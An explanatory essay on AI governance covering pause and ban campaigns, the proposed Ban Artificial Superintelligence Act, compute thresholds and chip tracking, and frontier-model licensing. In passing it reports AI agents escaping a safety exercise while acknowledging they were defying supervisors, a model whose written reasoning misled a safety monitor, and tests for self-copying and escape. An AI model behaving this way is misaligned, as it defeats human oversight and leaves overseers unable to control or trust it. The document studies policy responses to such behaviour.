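The first large public campaign asked for less than MIRI wanted. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little.

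The letter, the most famous early document of the movement, combined remedies that the critics tend to treat as rivals. It described a technical problem but also an out-of-control race between companies. It called for developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Governments would meanwhile create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for harm. The letter also called for public funding of technical safety research.

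No major company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company within months. Some opponents thought a six-month pause was too short to solve anything but long enough to help competitors who ignored the letter. Others objected that a pause would delay benefits such as new medicines. The signatories had no way to answer the objection about competitors, since a letter can't bind anyone.

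In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that replaced a fixed period with two conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Alignment research could help to satisfy the first condition, but even a company that had completely solved alignment would still need public support to build superintelligence.

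The statement left open who would measure consensus, and how anyone would recognize superintelligence in time to prohibit it. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatories as different as Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, but it left lawmakers to settle both questions.

### Four organizations with related aims

The campaign groups share a diagnosis but differ in how much they want to stop and whom they try to persuade.

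| Organization | What it wants | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A worldwide halt to frontier development | Treaty drafts, research on verification, books and briefings |
| ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence | Approaches to lawmakers and campaigns that help the public contact them |
| PauseAI | A pause on training the most powerful general models until developers can make them safe and democratic bodies can control them | Volunteers, local groups and street protests |
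| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence, within a broader program that includes nuclear weapons and biotechnology | Open letters, grants, policy work and published safety grades for AI companies |

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents prohibition as the way to prevent extinction and offers visitors a page for taking action. After the summer's break-ins, ControlAI's head, Miotti (2026), argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. The same week, several leaders at the United Nations called for restraint on superintelligence. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but thought the situation required practical solutions.

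None of these groups mainly asks AI companies for better alignment research. The Future of Life Institute comes closest when it grades companies on safety. A company can raise its grade by improving its own practices, though an outsider still assigns the grade.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. The bill cites the campaigners' 2023 letter and 2025 statement, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post about the bill.

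Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Evidence of misalignment was therefore part of the stated case for a ban.

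*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Companies building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

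The most revealing part is a list of six "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction. These are all properties of a model, and several are signs of misalignment. The critics argue that locating danger in the model leads to repairs by the company, but here it leads to a criminal ban. Nobody could lawfully develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the characteristics, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

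That breadth is also the bill's main legal weakness. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the first listed characteristic is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. By their description, the bill would outlaw models that companies already have, and it would penalize reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, which Roll Call reported, that the bill would not pause all AI systems and would leave room for medical breakthroughs. Congress could fix some of this by requiring a minimum level of capability, but someone would have to measure that capability.

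The other common objection is that a ban in the United States would help China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek such an agreement, a task Sanders compares to the nuclear treaties between Reagan and Gorbachev, but the domestic pause would take effect with or without one. President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so the administration that would have to negotiate the agreement had publicly committed itself to a race.

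Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass when it appeared. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee that month and has not moved since. In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency, but the declaration had no legal effect. Democrats won both chambers in November, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. He is set to chair the health and labor committee, where he could hold hearings, though the bill went to a different committee. Trump could also veto it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks this bill might win Republican votes.

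### Alignment researchers against a halt

Many people who study misalignment reject this remedy. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire because alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on the newest models, and a pause would leave them working on weaker ones. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, she argued, so when it ended developers could jump to much more powerful systems with little time to learn from the steps in between. A pause might also move development to less cautious countries.

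The 2026 incidents partly support this argument. Mythos 5 was harder to deter than the weaker Opus 4.7, and researchers limited to the older model could not have discovered that. But the incidents also weaken the argument, because the same researchers now have plenty of misbehavior to study in existing models. They would still have years of work to do on these models if a halt at today's level kept them from studying future ones. How much that work could achieve depends on whether superintelligence will fail in the same ways as current models, and MIRI doubts that it will.

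Others favor a halt in principle but don't expect one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, wrote in 2023 that a long, global and well-enforced pause could significantly reduce the risk, but that the world was not united enough to impose it. He supported company safety policies as a step toward regulation. Some company heads also give conditional support to slowing down. In the March press release, Sanders's office quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would join, and Dario Amodei as in favor of trying to slow down on a similar condition. Such support commits them to little while the condition remains unmet. It also means that a government able to bind everyone might meet less resistance than one that bound only its own companies.

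### How typical are the campaigners?

People worried about misalignment agree much more about the danger than about the remedy. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which Bensinger and colleagues quote, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no policy. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even groups that lobby on superintelligence do not all support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the issue seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

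Support for a halt among the wider public is just as hard to measure. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That is far more people than have joined any of these organizations, but respondents weren't asked whether they wanted development to stop. Open letters are no better a guide, because they list the people who signed but not how many refused.

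The campaigns refute a strong version of the critique, that anyone who accepts the misalignment framing will favor research inside AI companies. MIRI accepted the framing more completely than most and came to want the decision taken away from the companies. Its history suggests that the remedy people prefer also depends heavily on whether they think alignment research can succeed in time. Those who doubt that it can have a reason to campaign for a halt instead of joining a laboratory.

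A narrower version of the critique still holds. MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical work, though never inside a frontier developer, and turned to governments only after it had lost hope in that work. If people usually try research first, external limits will tend to arrive late. Sorting by optimism may also affect what companies hear, since people who think the problem is hopeless are less likely to take a job solving it. But the sorting is far from complete. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly supported the bill, which would stop his employer from building superintelligence.

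## How could control of computing power limit training from outside?

MIRI's draft agreement would limit AI training by keeping track of chips. Governments can use the same approach for less drastic aims, such as finding out who is training a very large model or keeping advanced chips from a rival. Researchers call this approach compute governance ("compute" means computing power). A company that trains frontier models depends on other firms to design, manufacture and often house its chips, and a government can regulate those firms as well as the developer.

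### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for controlling chips first. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and only one customer at a time can use a given chip's capacity.

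Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make chips a good point of control. Large training runs are detectable, because they take thousands of chips in data centers that need a lot of power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the largest class existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most advanced AI chips and relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

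Sastry and colleagues think that if governments waited until a company released a model and then regulated its use, they would be too late to prevent the worst risks. Running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies are hard to find, and thieves may hold some of them. They also warn that a future model might pursue unintended goals and cause harm while its developer was still using it only internally. They treat this worry about misalignment as a reason for outsiders to watch training. Five of the paper's nineteen authors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI at the time, although not every author endorsed every idea in it.

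### Counting the operations in a training run

Laws usually measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

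A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, and several American measures have used 10^26. The larger model exceeds both thresholds, while the smaller one would exceed only the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft.

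Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, training the larger model would occupy 50,000 H100s for about 70 days, while training the smaller one would occupy 2,000 for about three months.

The formula covers pre-training but not the reinforcement learning that follows, which can also use a lot of computing power. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, its total would fall to 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A law therefore has to specify what developers must count.

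### Seeing, steering and stopping

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things that governments could do with control over chips. The mildest is visibility, their term for knowing who has large amounts of computing power and what they are doing with it. Governments could require cloud companies, which rent out chips, to identify their customers and report very large jobs. They could also keep an international register of advanced chips, or have chips keep secure logs that a developer could later show to inspectors.

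Allocation means changing who gets computing power. A government might buy chips for university researchers or block chip exports to a rival. A more radical version is a compute reserve, which would buy up chips and release them slowly. If the reserve's managers thought AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt, they might fill only half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months.

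Enforcement means using chips to stop people from breaking a rule. Manufacturers could restrict the connections between chips so that buyers couldn't link thousands of them into one training cluster. A chip could also carry a digital license and stop working if the regulator didn't renew it. Or a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it electronically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call such technical enforcement highly speculative and say nobody has proved it would work reliably.

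Control of computing power can prevent a training run, either by keeping the developer from getting chips or by requiring a regulator's signature to switch them on. If the developer only has to report the run, it can still go ahead.

### Rules in force and rules repealed

The rules that existed in early December 2026 mostly concern visibility and exports.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
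| EU AI Act | Places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | In force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Required reports to the US government on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
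| AI Diffusion Rule | Would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled some model weights | Mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| US chip export controls | Require licenses to sell advanced chips to China and some other countries | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| US remote-access rule | Restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve companies from embargoed countries | In force since November 19, 2026 |
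| Chip Security Act | Would require checks on where exported chips are | Before Congress |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest the United States came to federal oversight of domestic AI training. It required developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

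The AI Diffusion Rule, another Biden measure, stayed in the regulations longer. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removed parts included controls on model weights, the learned parameters needed to run a model.

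The November rule also closed a gap in the export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they couldn't buy, using data centers in other countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which could do just under 10^25 operations in a year of training. The rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

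The stated purpose of these controls is national security. According to the rule's text, which Johnson quotes, the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. BIS (2026) described the rule as a way to stop people from getting around existing restrictions. The controls have also changed with trade policy. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. That payment does not make models trained on the chips safer.

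The United States thus uses its control of chips against foreign developers, but no rule in the table caps how much computing power an American company may use for training at home. The misalignment framing doesn't explain this difference well. A government that thought of AI mainly as a race with China would have reason to restrict Chinese companies and spare its own.

### Finding out where the chips are

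Export controls work only if officials can find the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 because, during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, Nvidia got the impression that the company didn't want it to look inside some of the boxes.

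The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips. Inspections, statements by companies and electronic "pings" could all qualify. In a typical ping check, a chip answers a message from a computer at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from that computer.

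The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia has since announced that specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States must use its location-checking tool. That makes the association's doubts about feasibility less credible, though Nvidia could drop this policy on its own, which it couldn't do if the requirement were law.

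The bill may also be weaker than it sounds. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods and gives it up to a year to impose them. The inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that they should be random, as in nuclear inspections, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. Negotiators were considering including the bill in the annual defense act, which was due to be finalized in December. Even a perfect location check would not show who was renting a chip in Malaysia.

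### What a threshold can miss

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, or change a finished model's behavior, typically with less than 1% of the computing power used to pre-train it.

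Training is also becoming more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which would put it below the EU's threshold. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models at any time will still need the most computing power, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. Their argument addresses the danger from whichever model is most advanced, but if a fixed level of ability is dangerous, more and more developers will be able to reach it with training runs that fall below the threshold.

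A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators might not have the staff to check them all. If lawmakers raised the threshold to reduce the number, they would exempt models as powerful as those that had once seemed to need supervision.

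Computing power also matters after training, because a model can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for longer or try many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computing power could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. An older model, however, may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computing power. A law that counted computing power used after training would have to regulate how people use a model, which varies from one customer to the next. One proposal is to keep the 10^26 threshold and also cover some systems above a lower one.

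In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as one tool among many. They think regulators should supplement them with tests of what a model can do, and they reject the debate over which is better. A threshold is inexpensive to apply, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. This defense works if regulators use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't justify a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe.

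### Privacy and the power of the state

Monitoring and controlling computing power can also do harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports from cloud companies could reveal private information and trade secrets, and that a government database of training runs would attract spies. Hackers or a misaligned AI system might exploit a remote off switch. Large companies could try to use the regulator's power to their own advantage, and a government could use it to suppress dissent.

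They propose leaving small-scale computing alone, using technology that reveals as little as possible, reviewing the controls regularly and limiting them to risks that justify acting in advance. Exempting home computers would protect most people's privacy, but it would do less to prevent concentrated power, because an official who could veto the largest training runs would still control an important industry. In June, the US government made Anthropic switch off two models without giving details of the security concern. A regulator with a switch built into the chips could do the same without the company's cooperation, so a right to be given reasons and to appeal would matter even more.

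### Limits that don't depend on alignment

An inspector can count chips and operations without knowing anything about a model's goals, which is useful when tests for misalignment are unreliable. The model's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in the PyPI incident, but nothing a model writes can change how many operations its training took. However, the count doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that no mechanism in a chip can distinguish "good AI" from "bad AI".

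A compute threshold constrains a developer more when it is a ceiling than when it only triggers further duties. Under the ceiling in MIRI's draft, a company must stop at the threshold even if it can show that its model is aligned. The EU and California thresholds trigger duties, and a company that meets them may train as large a model as it likes. If those duties consist mainly of testing its own models, much of the judgment returns to the company.

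A regulator could also check a developer's count against its cloud provider's records, since cloud companies usually bill by the hour for each chip. If the developer owns its data centers, it keeps both sets of records, so the regulator would need inspectors or secure logs on the chips to check them.

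## Would licensing frontier models entrench the largest companies?

A regulator can use chip counts and training totals to identify who is building a very large model. Under licensing, the developer would also need the regulator's permission before training or releasing the model. This is an obvious remedy for someone worried about misalignment, since it lets an outsider stop a dangerous model before it does harm. The most common objection is that licensing would protect companies that already hold a license by making it harder for others to compete, a concern that has little to do with alignment.

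### From application to revocation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out one of the first detailed licensing schemes. It would require a license to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. Some of the paper's two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

Suppose a company plans a large training run under this scheme. To get a development license, it must show the regulator that its security can keep thieves from taking the model, that it has assessed the risks of the run and that it keeps a register of safety incidents. After training, it must show that the model meets a set of safety standards to get a deployment license, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The company must keep reporting to the regulator after release. The regulator can demand documents, inspect premises and order audits.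 If it finds a serious breach, it can publicize the breach, fine the company or revoke the license.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest licensing development because thieves can steal a model, and employees can start using it, before its release. The break-ins during Anthropic's pre-release tests support this argument, because a license required only for deployment would not yet have applied.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework that would require companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. Licenses would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with state attorneys general. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, suggested in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*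 that applicants should have to show, among other things, how good their model is at strategic deception, writing malware, designing biological weapons and replicating on its own.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for something similar at a Senate hearing that May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether they can copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results.

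Altman was less definite about when licensing should start. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, rather than for what existing models could do. On that account, the license would not have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling at the time.

Anderljung and colleagues also thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and acknowledged that the standards had no robust set of tests to rely on. Neel Guha and colleagues made this gap central to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal study of licensing and other proposals. A licensing agency needs agreed technical criteria and staff who can apply them. If it lacks these, its licenses could keep out competitors without making AI safer.

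### The unofficial license of 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a license for a frontier model. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that refuse. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that the tests would look for weaponization and loss of control. Sanders and Casar's bill, with its federal charters, comes closer to full licensing. President Trump's June order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

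Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the order created a licensing regime anyway. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he pointed out that the government had withdrawn public access to Fable 5 and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. He complained that nobody, including the officials who granted approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Constantin described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

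Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 and showed it to a select group of technology companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that they generally left out smaller companies and those that publish their models. In September, 28 organizations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in mid-October the framework was still secret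 and it was unclear which models it covered.

The reviews themselves mostly burden the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. A company could refuse, but executives thought refusing would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. The arrangement therefore gives the leaders an extra duty as well as better information than their rivals. Publishing the framework would remove that advantage but leave the duty in place.

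### What a license costs

A formal license could entrench large companies by imposing costs that small companies can't easily bear, by letting established companies influence the standards, or by restricting models that anyone can download.

If a license cost a developer $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would add 10% to a $50 million training budget but only 0.25% to a $2 billion one. Exempting developers that spend less than $100 million on training would spare the developer with the smaller budget this cost, but a developer that raised its training budget from $99 million to $101 million would then pay $7 million for $2 million of extra training.

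The government could reduce that jump with the kind of subsidies for smaller organizations that Anderljung and colleagues suggest. For example, a developer might pay 5 cents toward the license for each dollar it spends on training above $100 million, reaching the full $5 million at $200 million. The table shows the license cost as a share of the training budget under each design.

| Training budget | No exemption | Exemption below $100 million | Exemption with gradual phase-in |
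|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| $99 million | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| $101 million | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

With the plain exemption, a company might keep its budget at $99 million or split its work among several smaller models. The exemption would then protect small developers while discouraging them from growing into serious competitors. With the phase-in, the same $2 million of extra training would cost the company $2.05 million in total.

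Waiting for a decision could cost a small company more than the application itself. A startup that spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, and has no other product to sell, would lose $20 million during a two-month review. A large company would also lose sales, but it would still have income from its existing products. A short legal deadline for decisions might therefore help small developers more than a cheaper application would.

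The effect on competition also depends on whether the license applies to a model or to a company. If each model needs one, a developer that releases four a year pays $20 million. If the company needs only one, it can spread the cost over all its models, which favors companies with many products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under such a rule, a small company could train one unusually large model without a license, which would help competition but leave a serious gap if the model were dangerous.

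Fixed costs can also be an argument for a single national rule. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* says that complex and inconsistent obligations favor large companies, which can absorb the legal costs. It concludes that the country needs a clearer national framework. By that reasoning, one federal license could be easier for a startup to comply with than many different state laws.

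### Evidence from privacy and medicine

The best-known recent evidence that regulation can favor large technology companies comes from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that supplied services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised market concentration by 17%. Much of the increase came from the growing relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

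The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also didn't require vendors to get a license. Websites had to judge for themselves which vendors were safe, and a familiar name may have seemed safer. A license could reduce this problem by giving customers official evidence that an unfamiliar company had met the same standard as Google.

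Drug approval is closer to what Anderljung and colleagues have in mind. In a 1990 study, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American drug companies with British ones to estimate the effect of stricter American regulation. He found the stricter regulation sharply reduced innovation by smaller American companies. Larger ones also became less productive in research, but gained sales because they faced less competition. This supports the worry about entrenchment, but it doesn't show the stricter rules were a mistake, since they also kept ineffective or dangerous drugs off the market.

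### Who writes the standards?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. A rule that keeps out new competitors is worth a great deal to each established company but costs each customer only a little, so the companies have more reason to lobby than the customers do. Stigler listed control over entry among the main benefits an industry can seek from the state, and occupational licensing was one of his examples.

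AI regulation may be especially vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. In a small example from the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job and promised to send the senator details of the tests he had in mind.

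The process that Anderljung and colleagues describe also gives companies early influence. Developers, working with academics and civil society groups, would try out safety practices, which could become best practices, then national standards and eventually legal requirements. A company whose practice became the standard would have little to change. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a separate threshold for misalignment, while OpenAI's 2025 framework treated several related dangers as research topics. A regulator that copied either policy would create more new work for the other company, and a company founded later would have had no say in the rules.

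To guard against regulatory capture, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators involve a wide range of groups, use independent experts, rotate staff between roles and make departing officials wait before working for the companies they regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley also asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules. Regulators would still need technical knowledge, and a waiting period could make hiring harder if the best-qualified candidates expect to return to the industry.

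Capture can also lead to weak rules or none. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favor some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider. Critics of the misalignment framing make a similar complaint. But the study collected expert opinions and did not measure how much companies had influenced any law.

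### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run or change the models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. This makes such models hard to license, because a regulator could revoke a license but couldn't recall the copies. The regulator would have to decide before release whether a model would be safe after other people had removed its safeguards. For a powerful model, that requirement could amount to a ban on publishing it.

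Some supporters of licensing want this result. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organization RAND, told the Senate in 2023 that companies should not be able to share models freely above a certain size and capability. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists him and Altman among those who had called for licensing. Altman wanted to exempt less capable open-source models, but they would lose the exemption once they became as capable as the models that need a license.

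Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued against licensing frontier models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He said developers can't guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they could for a computer, because the harm depends on what people do with it. He thought rules requiring such a guarantee would limit access to the full models to a few companies and governments, and that this would be a dangerous concentration of power if the models are as powerful as supporters of licensing believe.

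In a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued on more practical grounds that as training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to build capable models, with or without permission. They added that licensing would leave more products dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

These are good reasons not to license ordinary models, but they are less persuasive for a model that pursues harmful goals on its own. Anthropic could search its records for further incidents because the models ran on systems it could monitor. Nobody could have searched for incidents involving copies on private computers, and switching off the originals would not have stopped the copies. But wider access would help outside researchers find such problems, so the case for publishing a model depends partly on how easily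 people can fix or contain them.

The White House framework favors American companies' open models by exempting them from government review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*; Ramkumar). A closed model that is very good at hacking may therefore go through review, while an equally capable American open model does not, even though its developer could never withdraw it after release.

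Some supporters of open models are large companies. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that these models widen access and encourage competition. Nvidia makes open models and sells the chips that people use to run them. In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). An exemption for open models can thus help a very large company without helping a startup that has a closed model.

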